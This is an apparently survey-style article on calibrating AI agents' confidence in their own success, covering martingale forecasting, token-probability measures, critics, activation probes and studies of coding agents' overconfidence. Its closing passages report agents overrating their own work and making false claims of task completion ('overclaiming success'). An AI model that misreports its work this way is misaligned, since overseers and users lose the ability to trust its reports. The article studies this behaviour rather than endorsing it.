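| 3 | Search for a headmaster whose student won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Search for headmaster, laureate and ambassador together | 55% |
| 5 | Open the Wikipedia page on Francis L. Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Search for Nobel laureates from his school | 90% |
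| 7 | Confirm the answer | 95% |

Bartels was the right answer. The product of the seven numbers is 11%, their mean is 74%, the lowest is 55% and the last is 95%. A team that stopped every run with a forecast below 50% would have stopped this one if it multiplied the numbers, but would have let it continue under any of the other three methods. The right method depends on what the numbers estimate, and asking only for "confidence" doesn't specify that.

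### Multiplying estimates that a step is correct

If each number is the probability that its step is correct given that all earlier steps were correct, then by the chain rule, the product of the numbers is the probability that all seven steps are correct.

An agent asked about its current step will not usually assume that its earlier steps were correct. Suppose it is 80% sure that it has opened the right file, and its edit will be correct if the file is right and wrong otherwise. If someone asks how likely the edit is to be correct, the agent should answer 80% again. Multiplying the two answers gives 64%, although the chance that both steps are correct is 80%. The factor for the edit should be 100%, its chance of being correct if the file is right.

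Estimates also go out of date. If the agent gives an edit a 60% chance of being right and a later test shows that it was, the factor for that edit should rise to nearly 100%, but a product of the original estimates still uses 60%.

Finally, the product is a forecast of success only if the task requires every step. The agent abandoned its first three searches and still found Bartels. Excluding those searches raises the product from 11% to 40%.

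*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) uses the multiplication rule to explain why an agent's confidence at the last step may be too high. If the steps are independent and all required, the chance of finishing the task is the product of the steps' chances of success, which can't exceed the smallest of them. The last step's number is normally at least as large as the smallest, so it is too optimistic. Confidence in the Bartels run rose from 11% to 55% to 95%, but the argument doesn't apply there because the task didn't require the abandoned searches.

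### Replacing estimates that the run will succeed

Each number could instead be the probability that the whole run will succeed, given everything so far, which is the quantity Hathidara asks for. The newest estimate already takes account of the earlier steps, so it should replace the older ones rather than be multiplied by them, just as Tuesday's forecast of rain on Saturday replaces Monday's. The forecast for the Bartels run is therefore 70% at the first step and 95% at the last.

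A coherent forecaster of this kind should not expect its estimate to change on average. Write hₜ for the history of the run up to step t, and Mₜ for the probability of success given that history. The next step will add some new information x, such as a search result or a failed test. By the law of total probability,

Mₜ = Σₓ P(x | hₜ) × P(success | hₜ, x).

The last factor is the estimate the forecaster will hold after seeing x, so the right-hand side is the average of its possible next estimates, weighted by how likely each one is:

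Mₜ = E[Mₜ₊₁ | hₜ].

For example, an agent is about to run a test that it expects to pass with probability 0.8. If the test passes, its chance of finishing the task will be 80%, and if the test fails, 30%. Its estimate before the test must be 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%. By the same argument, the expected estimate at any later step is also 70%. Mathematicians call a series with this property a *martingale*.

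The estimate can still move a lot in a single run, and it can fall several times in a row. Suppose the agent in the Bartels run expected a good lead to raise its estimate to 85% and a search without one to lower it by five points. The falls from 70% to 65%, 60% and 55% are then coherent if the agent gave the three searches a 1 in 4, 1 in 5 and 1 in 6 chance of finding a lead. Before each search, the small chance of a large rise balanced the larger chance of a five-point drop.

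If someone can predict that an agent's estimates will decline, the agent is miscalibrated on at least one step. Suppose that over many runs in which an agent says 70% at step 1, its average estimate at step 4 is 55%. The estimates can't be calibrated at both steps, because 70% of these runs would succeed if the first were calibrated and 55% if the later ones were. The actual success rate shows where the agent is miscalibrated. If it is 55%, anyone using the agent's estimates can improve them by reading 70% at step 1 as 55%.

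This check has to include runs that ended before step 4, with their results counted as 0% or 100%. Otherwise, quick successes drop out of the average, and a coherent forecaster may seem to grow more pessimistic. The final result also has to count as the last value in the series. If an agent always estimates 80% but only 40% of its runs succeed, its average falls by 40 points only when the results are included.

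The size of the changes provides another check. A coherent forecaster's changes at different steps are uncorrelated. If its first estimate is p, the squares of all its changes, including the final change to 0 or 1, should therefore add up to p(1 − p) on average. For a first estimate of 70%, this is 0.21. The squares add up to 0.105 in the Bartels run, but a single run can easily differ that much from the average. If the total were usually well above 0.21, the agent would be overreacting to what it sees.

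### Asking the agent

Verbal confidence is the easiest estimate to obtain. The agent receives its usual history and an instruction to state its confidence as a number, which takes only a few extra tokens. The method works with any model, including those that return only text.

Small models may not follow the instruction to give a number. On a simulated shopping site, Hathidara found that untrained Qwen2.5-7B gave a properly formed number in only 8% of samples. The software recorded a neutral 50% for the rest. Scores for a model like this therefore partly measure its ability to follow a format, which training can improve.

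A variant called P(True) prompts a model to judge whether the proposed action is correct and uses the probability the model assigns to the word "true" as the estimate. This gives a finer scale than the confidence scores models state, which tend to be round numbers, but it requires an extra model call and access to token probabilities.

### Token probabilities and entropy

A language model assigns a probability to every token before writing it. For an action of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, a common confidence score is their geometric mean,

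(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

Four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 have a score of 0.78, the geometric mean of those probabilities. The inverse of this score is the *perplexity*. *Entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and one bit when it is split evenly between two.

Measures based on token probabilities, such as perplexity, show how sure the model was of what to write, not how likely the action is to work. A model can be certain of a shell command that fails because a file is missing. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested perplexity alongside other estimates for single actions. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of recorded website tasks, perplexity scores had an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.37 for three models, so the actions that the models were surer of were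 less likely to be right. On a benchmark of phone apps, the same measure reached 0.68 to 0.75. A forecaster who uses token probabilities without checking them against past results could therefore trust the wrong steps.

Comparisons of token-based measures with verbal confidence also give mixed results. Li and colleagues tested models of 27 billion parameters or more and found that the agent's last stated confidence at the end of web-research runs beat four token-based measures in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Hathidara found that entropy predicted success better than stated confidence for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B in all three environments tested. This second comparison used a much smaller model and covered all steps instead of only the last.

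Token probabilities require almost no computation, but they are often unavailable. Li and colleagues tested only open-weight models for this reason. When Zeng and colleagues requested token probabilities from GPT-5.4 in tests on live websites, 46% of the replies didn't include any.

### Agreement between repeated runs

Another way to estimate an agent's reliability is to run it several times and compare the answers. One measure is *semantic entropy*, the entropy of the answers after they are grouped by meaning. If eight runs all give the same answer, the entropy is zero. If six agree and the other two share a different answer, it is 0.81 bits, and if all eight differ, it is 3 bits.

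Li and colleagues tested ten agreement measures on two models, GLM-4.7 and a Qwen3.5 model, with eight runs per task. On BrowseComp and its Chinese version, the best agreement measures had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.86, but the confidence stated at the end of a single run did better. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, a version of semantic entropy did better than stated confidence, with AUROCs of 0.78 versus 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and 0.82 versus 0.74 for GLM-4.7.

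Eight runs take eight times as much compute as one, and they produce answers only when they finish. The entropy of those answers is a single number for the task, so, like the agent's past success rate, it can't be used to distinguish a successful run from a failed one.

### A separate critic with a memory

A second model, or a separate call to the same one, can act as a critic that judges each action before the agent carries it out. Like the agent, an ordinary critic can judge whether an action looks sensible but not what will happen next. Zeng and colleagues give the critic a record of what happened after similar actions in earlier tasks.

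Their system, the Critic Experience Bank (CEB), works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action. The critic receives the task, the current page or screen, the history of the run and the proposed action.
2. The software searches the bank for similar situations and adds up to two actions that turned out to be productive and two that did not. Each record includes the critic's original score, so the critic can see where it was overconfident.
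3. The critic gives a probability that the action will advance the task.
4. After the run ends, a language model reviews the whole run five times and labels each step as productive or unproductive by majority vote. The software adds the labelled steps to the bank.

The bank starts empty, and neither model needs training. Zeng and colleagues tested CEB with GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Next on recorded websites, live websites, phone apps and shell tasks. CEB had the highest AUROC in all twelve combinations of model and task type, with scores from 0.64 to 0.78. With GPT-5.4 on Mind2Web, its calibration error was 0.18, compared with 0.50 for the agent's own stated confidence.

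The memory bank improved calibration more than ranking. In the same Mind2Web test, a critic without the bank had a calibration error of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.67. Adding the bank reduced the error to 0.18 but raised the AUROC only to 0.70. Each call used about 2,060 input tokens, nearly a third of them for the retrieved records. The method also requires a critic call at every step and five reviews after every run.

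The results depend heavily on what counts as a productive step. On Mind2Web, a step counted only if its action matched the benchmark's reference solution, and 19% of GPT-5.4's steps did. When a language model judged the steps and accepted sensible alternatives, 32% counted as productive, and the AUROC of the same scores rose from 0.70 to 0.84. On live websites, a step counted as productive if it came before or at the last milestone the run reached. A run's productive steps therefore always come first, so a score that fell at every step would rank them all above the run's other steps. Some of CEB's AUROC of about 0.76 on this benchmark may reflect how far the run has gone.

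CEB's estimates are for individual steps, but multiplying them would not give the probability that the run succeeds, because a run can succeed even if some of its steps are unproductive.

### Probes of internal activations

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, as the model processes text. A *probe* is a small statistical model that predicts something from these activations. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained probes to predict whether a run had succeeded.

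Their Action Representation Probe (ARP) takes the last layer's activations at the end of each action and averages them over the run. It leaves out the final submit command so that the probe can't rely on how the run ended. It then compresses the average to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns those numbers into one probability. A second method, Latent Trajectory Dynamics (LTD), uses 28 measures of how the activations move during the run, such as how far they shift between reasoning and acting, rather than the activations themselves.

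Mammen and colleagues compared both with two methods based on token probabilities. One was the average token probability, rescaled to match past results. The other was Zhang and colleagues' Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which uses 48 features of the token probabilities. The table gives the AUROC for three small coding models on three kinds of task.

| Model and task | Token probability | HTC | LTD | ARP |
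|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, shell | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, database | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, Python | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, shell | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, database | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Python | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, shell | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
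| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, database | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Python | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| **Average** | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

ARP beat HTC in eight of the nine cases. LTD did no better than HTC on average, so the useful extra information seems to come from the activations themselves rather than from how much they change.

These results come from runs of at most 10 turns, and the comparison does not include verbal confidence. Each model attempted each task only once, so the scores can't show whether ARP predicts how a particular run will end or only identifies hard tasks.

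A probe adds very little computation because the model has already produced the activations. Mammen and colleagues estimate that it takes less than 0.05 milliseconds per action. But using a probe requires access to the model's internals and a set of past runs with known results. Mammen and colleagues suggest applying the probe before each action takes effect, although the scores in the table use an average over the whole run.

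### Weighting some steps more than others

Token probabilities and entropies describe single steps, so a forecaster who uses them needs a way to combine them into a score for the run. A plain average treats a doubtful first search like a doubtful final answer. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give more weight to steps at which the agent seems to have lost its way. If Uᵢ is the uncertainty at step i and Wᵢ is its weight, the score for a run of N steps is

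U = √( (1/N) × Σᵢ (WᵢUᵢ)² ).

Squaring makes large values count for more. Uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.20, but this formula gives 0.26 when every weight is 1. Doubling the weight of the last step raises the score to 0.51.

The weights depend on two distances, which a small language model calculates. One measures how far the run has drifted from the original question, and the other measures how poorly an action's result fits the action. In the full version of SAUP, a *hidden Markov model*, which infers an unseen state from a series of noisy measurements, uses these distances to estimate whether the agent is on track, somewhat off track or far off track. Training this model requires runs in which people have labelled these states.

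Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP on question-answering agents built on two Llama 3 models and GPT-4o, using three question sets. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set, the uncertainty of the last step alone had an AUROC of 0.63. Combining all steps with equal weights raised it to 0.67, and weighting by the two distances raised it to 0.73. The hidden Markov model added less than 0.01, so the hand-labelling brought little benefit. The gains varied across combinations. With Llama 3 70B on 229 yes-or-no questions, the full method raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.78, but with GPT-4o on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the increase was only from 0.77 to 0.78.

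### New and inherited uncertainty

An agent can be certain at a step only because it made an arbitrary choice earlier. Suppose it can't tell which of two files contains a bug, opens one at random and then edits it without hesitation. The edit looks certain to anyone who examines that step alone, but nobody could have predicted before the run which edit the agent would make.

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate these two kinds of uncertainty. If yₜ is the decision at step t and x is the task, then

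H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + I(yₜ; y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ | x).

H is entropy. The first term on the right is the new uncertainty, which remains when the earlier decisions are known. The second is the inherited uncertainty, the *mutual information* between this decision and the earlier ones. In the example, the choice of file has one bit of new uncertainty. The edit has one bit of inherited uncertainty and no new uncertainty.

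Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would require following every possible path, so UProp samples ten runs instead. At each step of each run, it samples ten possible decisions and follows one. The more these ten decisions differ, the more uncertainty the next step inherits. This takes about a hundred samples for every step of an ordinary run.

The sum over all steps, which Duan and colleagues present as an estimate of the run's total uncertainty, counts some uncertainty more than once. The choice of file determines the edit, so together they contain one bit of uncertainty, but adding up the two steps gives two. The final score, which also includes a correction for length, is better understood as a ranking of runs that gives heavy weight to early doubtful choices.

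On shell tasks that needed about eight turns each, UProp had an average AUROC of 0.77 across five models, including GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek-V3. Averaging the ordinary entropy of the steps in the same samples gave 0.75. On a set of yes-or-no questions, UProp scored 0.63 and the entropy average scored 0.59. Without the inherited part, UProp's score on the shell tasks fell to 0.72, below the entropy average. UProp's gain is therefore better measured against the entropy average than against this reduced version, and is about 0.02 on the shell tasks and 0.04 on the questions.

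### Learning the weights from past runs

HTC leaves the weights to the data. Zhang and colleagues turn the token probabilities of a finished run into 48 features of four kinds:

- how confidence changes from step to step (19 features);
- what the first and last steps look like (14);
- how stable confidence is within steps (10);
- how many steps and tokens the run contains (5).

A logistic regression, fitted to a few hundred runs with known results, then sets the weight of each feature. One version drops most features that don't help. Calculating the features takes a few milliseconds, so most of the work is collecting and labeling the runs.

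HTC ranked runs moderately better than the average token probability at the last step, raising the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.75 on short factual questions, from 0.61 to 0.71 on graduate-level science questions and from 0.61 to 0.69 on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants. Calibration improved far more. On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error fell from 0.69 to 0.03, mainly because the regression learned from the marked runs how rarely the agent succeeded.

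Zhang and colleagues trained HTC on 3,446 runs pooled from seven benchmarks and got an AUROC of 0.84, higher than on any single benchmark. The five features that describe only the length of the run and its steps gave an AUROC of 0.78 on their own. Some of the score therefore comes from distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones, so AUROC should be lower when forecasting within one kind of task.

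The learned weights also transfer unevenly. Weights learned on short factual questions worked as well on HotpotQA as weights learned there. On the science questions, they gave a calibration error of 0.30 instead of 0.10. Training on all seven benchmarks gave the best calibration on GAIA, which was not among them, but training on GAIA's own runs gave a better ranking.

HTC's features describe a finished run, but Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating them from a run's first few steps as an early warning. They offer a proof that the best forecast from these features can't get worse as the run goes on. The proof assumes that the features of a longer run contain all the information in the features of its beginning. Averages don't meet this assumption, because a new average doesn't reveal the old one. A forecast that uses only the latest 48 features could therefore get worse during a run. The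 result does hold for a forecaster that keeps the whole history, since it can ignore the newest step.

Li and colleagues studied much longer runs, which averaged 32 steps on BrowseComp. They trained logistic regressions and a decision-tree method on stated confidence and four token-based measures, but none predicted the result better than stated confidence alone at any point in the run. At the end of the run, the last stated value also did at least as well as the mean, minimum or maximum of all the stated values. These five measures are much simpler than HTC's 48 features, so a richer set might still help. But if an agent's stated confidence is accurate, it probably already reflects much of the information in the other measures.

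## How well agents predict their own success before, during and after a task

In the previous section's web-research runs, where agents gave a short answer to a question, their stated confidence predicted the result fairly well. It is a much weaker predictor for coding agents, which modify a program.

### A second agent as forecaster

Kaddour and colleagues randomly sampled 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench whose tasks require changing an average of 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the sampled tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%.

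The agent that did the work did not make the forecasts. A separate agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. It could read files, search the code and look through the project's history, but it could not change anything or run any code, so it could not simply try the tests. The researchers used this second agent in four ways:

- Before the work, it saw only the bug report and the code.
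- During the work, it saw the record of the run up to 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps.
- After the work, it saw the finished patch, already applied to the code.
- In an adversarial review, it saw the same patch but had instructions to hunt for bugs before giving an estimate.

The table leaves out the estimates made during the work. Kaddour and colleagues give no intervals for two of Gemini's AUROCs.

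| Model (share solved) | Estimate | Mean | ECE | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| | Adversarial | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | Adversarial | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
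| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| | Adversarial | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

The average forecasts were all far too high. After the work, GPT's forecasts averaged 73%, but only 35% of the patches passed. Gemini's averaged 77% when 22% passed, and Claude's averaged 61% when 27% passed. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%. Always forecasting each model's overall success rate would have given better Brier scores (0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude) than the best the forecasters achieved (0.31, 0.51 and 0.26).

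The estimates also ranked the attempts poorly. Only one of the seven reported intervals lies entirely above 0.5, the value expected from guessing. Gemini's estimates before starting averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rate some tasks as harder than others.

For all three models, the forecasters ranked attempts slightly more accurately before the work than after it, even though they had less information. But the differences in AUROC are between 0.02 and 0.09, far smaller than the intervals, and none is statistically significant. The three models also attempted the same 100 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the tasks were different. One task asked for a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because a solution would need the exact name of a setting in another program, which it had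 no way to look up. After seeing a plausible patch, the forecaster gave 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that forecasters who see a finished patch focus on how reasonable the code looks and less on what makes the task hard.

Models might also be overconfident because they favour their own work. To test this, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini each judge 25 of its own patches and 25 of the other's. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's patches, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points. GPT's patches pass more often, so some of the difference is deserved. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favouring their own work can't be the main cause.

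### Doubt that does not track failure

The estimates made during the work fell steadily, then jumped when the forecaster saw the finished patch.

| Model | 25% of run | 50% | 75% | Finished patch | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. It fell about equally in successes and failures, and the average confidence in the two groups stayed within 5 points throughout, so a team could not have used the drop as a warning that a run was going wrong. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". The size of Claude's drop was weakly related to the result, but its confidence fell more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points).

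As the previous section showed, a coherent forecaster's average forecast should not drift in a predictable direction. Claude's average went from 58% to 17% and then to 61%, while the share of successes stayed at 27%. The forecasters were probably reacting to how the material looked. A run in progress contains false starts and unfinished edits that don't appear in a finished patch, and the instructions told the forecaster to consider signs of confusion.

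The falling average forecast can make calibration look better than it is. GPT's ECE at the 75% point was 0.19, its lowest in the experiment apart from recalibrated scores, but only because the average had moved closer to the base rate. Its AUROC there was just 0.53. Only Gemini's forecasters became better at ranking, with AUROC rising from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the other two. A live system could not use exactly these checkpoints, since nobody knows when a run is 75% complete until it has ended.

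### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

The adversarial prompt has the reviewer look for what is wrong with a patch instead of confirming that it is correct. One patch that failed was meant to make the library catalogue Open Library expose a new kind of book identifier. It added the identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer found this consistent with the existing code and gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The adversarial reviewer followed the data further and gave it 25%, because a later function would leave the new field out of the output.

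This prompt produced the lowest ECE of the three methods in the table above for every model. The reviewer could have achieved this by lowering every estimate by the same amount, which brings the average closer to a low base rate without improving the ranking. It could also have lowered the estimates for failed patches more than those for successful ones, in which case the adjustments reflect information about the patches themselves.

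The prompt lowered GPT's estimates about equally, by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 on patches that failed. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on passing patches and 18 on failing ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. This raised Gemini's AUROC from 0.51 to 0.57 and Claude's from 0.55 to 0.64. With so few successes, however, differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

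Using the adversarial prompt to shift all estimates by a similar amount is an expensive way to calibrate them. The adversarial reviewer took 23.4 steps and cost $0.52 per patch, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for the ordinary reviewer. For GPT, the simple curve fit from the first section calibrated the ordinary reviewer's estimates far better than the prompt did, although a fit can achieve this by moving nearly every estimate close to 35%. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also reports that, for programs that models write in one go, recalibrated scores matched the observed frequencies much better but predicted little beyond the benchmark's overall pass rate. The prompt's one clear advantage is that it needs no record of past results.

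Asking a model to find faults can also make it reject correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, correct and buggy versions of short programs and asked whether each met its written requirement. The models rejected more of the correct programs when the prompt also required an explanation and a proposed fix than when it asked only for yes or no. If a team sends doubtful patches to human reviewers, such false alarms would waste the reviewers' time.

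Instructing reviewers to be adversarial also does not replace running the code. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which describes a system for finding security holes, reports that more than 80 agents, some of them dedicated adversarial reviewers, all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular flaw, but a single test showed that it did not. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could not run such a test, so their results may understate what a reviewer with full access could do.

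### Asking the agent that does the work

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked agents to estimate their own chances of success as they worked. They gave the agents 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a budget of 70 tool calls for each. After every call, a message told the agent how many calls it had used and asked how likely it was to fix the problem with the rest. The agent gave one last estimate when it submitted its work. The instructions said that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task.

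Barkan and colleagues tested five OpenAI and five Claude configurations, including GPT-4o, o1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All ten overestimated their success. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked through a task, although the researchers had expected familiarity with the task to improve the estimates. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident.

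Ranking, measured by AUROC, improved significantly from the first estimate to the last for four of the ten configurations (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning). The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps, because they quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve. It then fell below its starting value, because they slowly became confident on tasks they went on to fail. For several of them, AUROC recovered when they reviewed the submitted work. Models that reasoned before answering did no better in calibration or ranking than those that did not.

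Part of the late change may come from how Barkan and colleagues averaged finished runs. If an agent submitted its work after 30 calls, they carried its estimate from that call forward to every later point up to 70. As more runs finish, a growing share of the average comes from estimates that agents made when they believed they were done.

### Reasonable decisions from optimistic estimates

Overconfidence matters most when a failed attempt is penalized. Barkan and colleagues tested models in this situation by offering them a series of nine contracts, each for one short Python task. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result, which stayed in the conversation for the next decision. The researchers ran 512 such series. Half the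 tasks were ones that every model had solved and half were ones that every model had failed, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

With these payments, the expected profit on a contract is 2p − 1 dollars, where p is the probability of success. Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance of success on every task. By that estimate, it would earn an average of 60 cents per contract, so it accepts them all. But it succeeds on only half, so its actual profit is zero. A perfect forecaster would accept only the tasks it could solve and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

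GPT-4.1 behaved much like the overconfident model in this example. It kept accepting contracts nearly as often after repeated failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than the Sonnets. No model fully corrected its estimates. After eight contracts, they all still predicted success on more than half of the tasks.

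The improvement came mainly from caution, since the models' AUROCs rose only slightly. A model that accepts every task gains nothing from any ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones, but it benefits from that ability once it begins to decline the tasks it rates lowest. Sonnet 3.5's estimates fell much less than its acceptance rate, which Barkan and colleagues attribute to risk aversion. For example, if a model accepts only tasks it rates above 80%, lowering many estimates from 85% to 75% turns many acceptances into refusals.

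In nearly all its decisions, each model accepted the contract if its estimated chance of success was above a certain threshold and declined if it was below. Barkan and colleagues therefore conclude that the models decide approximately rationally, given their beliefs about their chances. The format probably helped the decisions match the estimates, because the model wrote both on the same line, with the estimate first. The instructions also warned from the start that failure on an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence, so some of the models' growing caution may have come from following this warning.

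Agents do not always act on their judgments so consistently in longer tasks. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 64 command-line tasks that it could not properly complete as written, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of the tasks, but it stopped in the required way and gave the right reason in only 26. Some of the gap arose because those requirements were strict. The agent was also judging whether anyone could do the task, which differs from estimating its own ability.

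### Why confidence fell in one experiment and rose in the other

In both studies, every model was overconfident, and the models' estimates were at best a modest guide to which attempts would succeed. As the work went on, confidence fell among the Claude Opus 4.5 forecasters in one study but rose among the Claude Sonnet agents in the other.

The two studies differ most obviously in who made the estimate. Kaddour and colleagues' forecaster started fresh at each checkpoint, read another agent's unfinished work and could not run anything. Barkan and colleagues' agent had chosen the approach itself, could run tests, and had all its earlier estimates in the conversation. As an earlier section showed, language models tend to continue a text as it began, so an agent that has already written 80% ten times may be slow to lower its estimate to 40%.

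The two studies also had no models in common, used benchmarks of different difficulty (SWE-bench Verified is easier than SWE-bench Pro), and asked their questions at different points, one at 50% of a run and the other at the 35th tool call. An experiment that asked both the working agent and a fresh observer to predict success at the same steps could separate these explanations. In much longer web-research runs, Li and colleagues found that the working agent's confidence became far more predictive after its last change of direction.

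### Results on newer models

Developers have since replaced most of these models. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest match to Kaddour and colleagues' design that uses newer ones. Eight models controlled a simulated household robot through 100 tasks, from waving a hand to chores with several parts, such as washing its face and then eating some bread. In about half the runs, the simulator interfered at least once, for example by making the robot drop what it was holding. Before, during and after each task, the agent listed the task requirements it expected to meet or believed it had met, and gave the probability that its list was exactly right.

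| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
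| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The models were still generally overconfident, but their estimates separated successes from failures far better than the estimates for patches in the coding experiments did. Newer models may be better at this. The range of tasks also makes ranking easier, since even a crude forecaster can tell that waving is easier than a chore with several parts.

In this study, the models expected at the start to meet nearly all the requirements, and they lowered that expectation towards the real result as they worked. When an agent changed its list between two steps, the new list was right 36 to 59 percentage points more often than the old one, depending on the model. The set-up favoured later estimates, because no agent could know in advance that the simulator would make it drop the bread. Recalibrating the scores using results from other tasks reduced the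 ECE of the estimates made before and after the work to between 0.07 and 0.14, so a team with past results could remove much of the overconfidence.

Agents also overestimate their chances of success before starting command-line tasks. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared the large open model GLM-5.2 with two 9-billion-parameter models. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one, while the small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%) and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

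After finishing a task, some models now overrate their work and others underrate it. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild programs from scratch and then score their own work from 0 to 100 without seeing the hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself scores in the mid-90s for programs that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, often by more than 10 points. This may be mainly because it scored 96.8% overall, which left little room for overestimates. On the source code of the PHP language, both newer models guessed about 70 when their real scores were 7 and 14.5. In a test of agents answering questions, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while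 Claude Fable 5's confidence nearly matched its accuracy when the evidence was easy to find.

Most users rely on the agent's closing message rather than asking for a probability. That message is a forecast with only a few possible values. Developers have begun to track false closing messages. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's safety reports on its Claude 5 models score false claims of completion, and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours it found in coding work.

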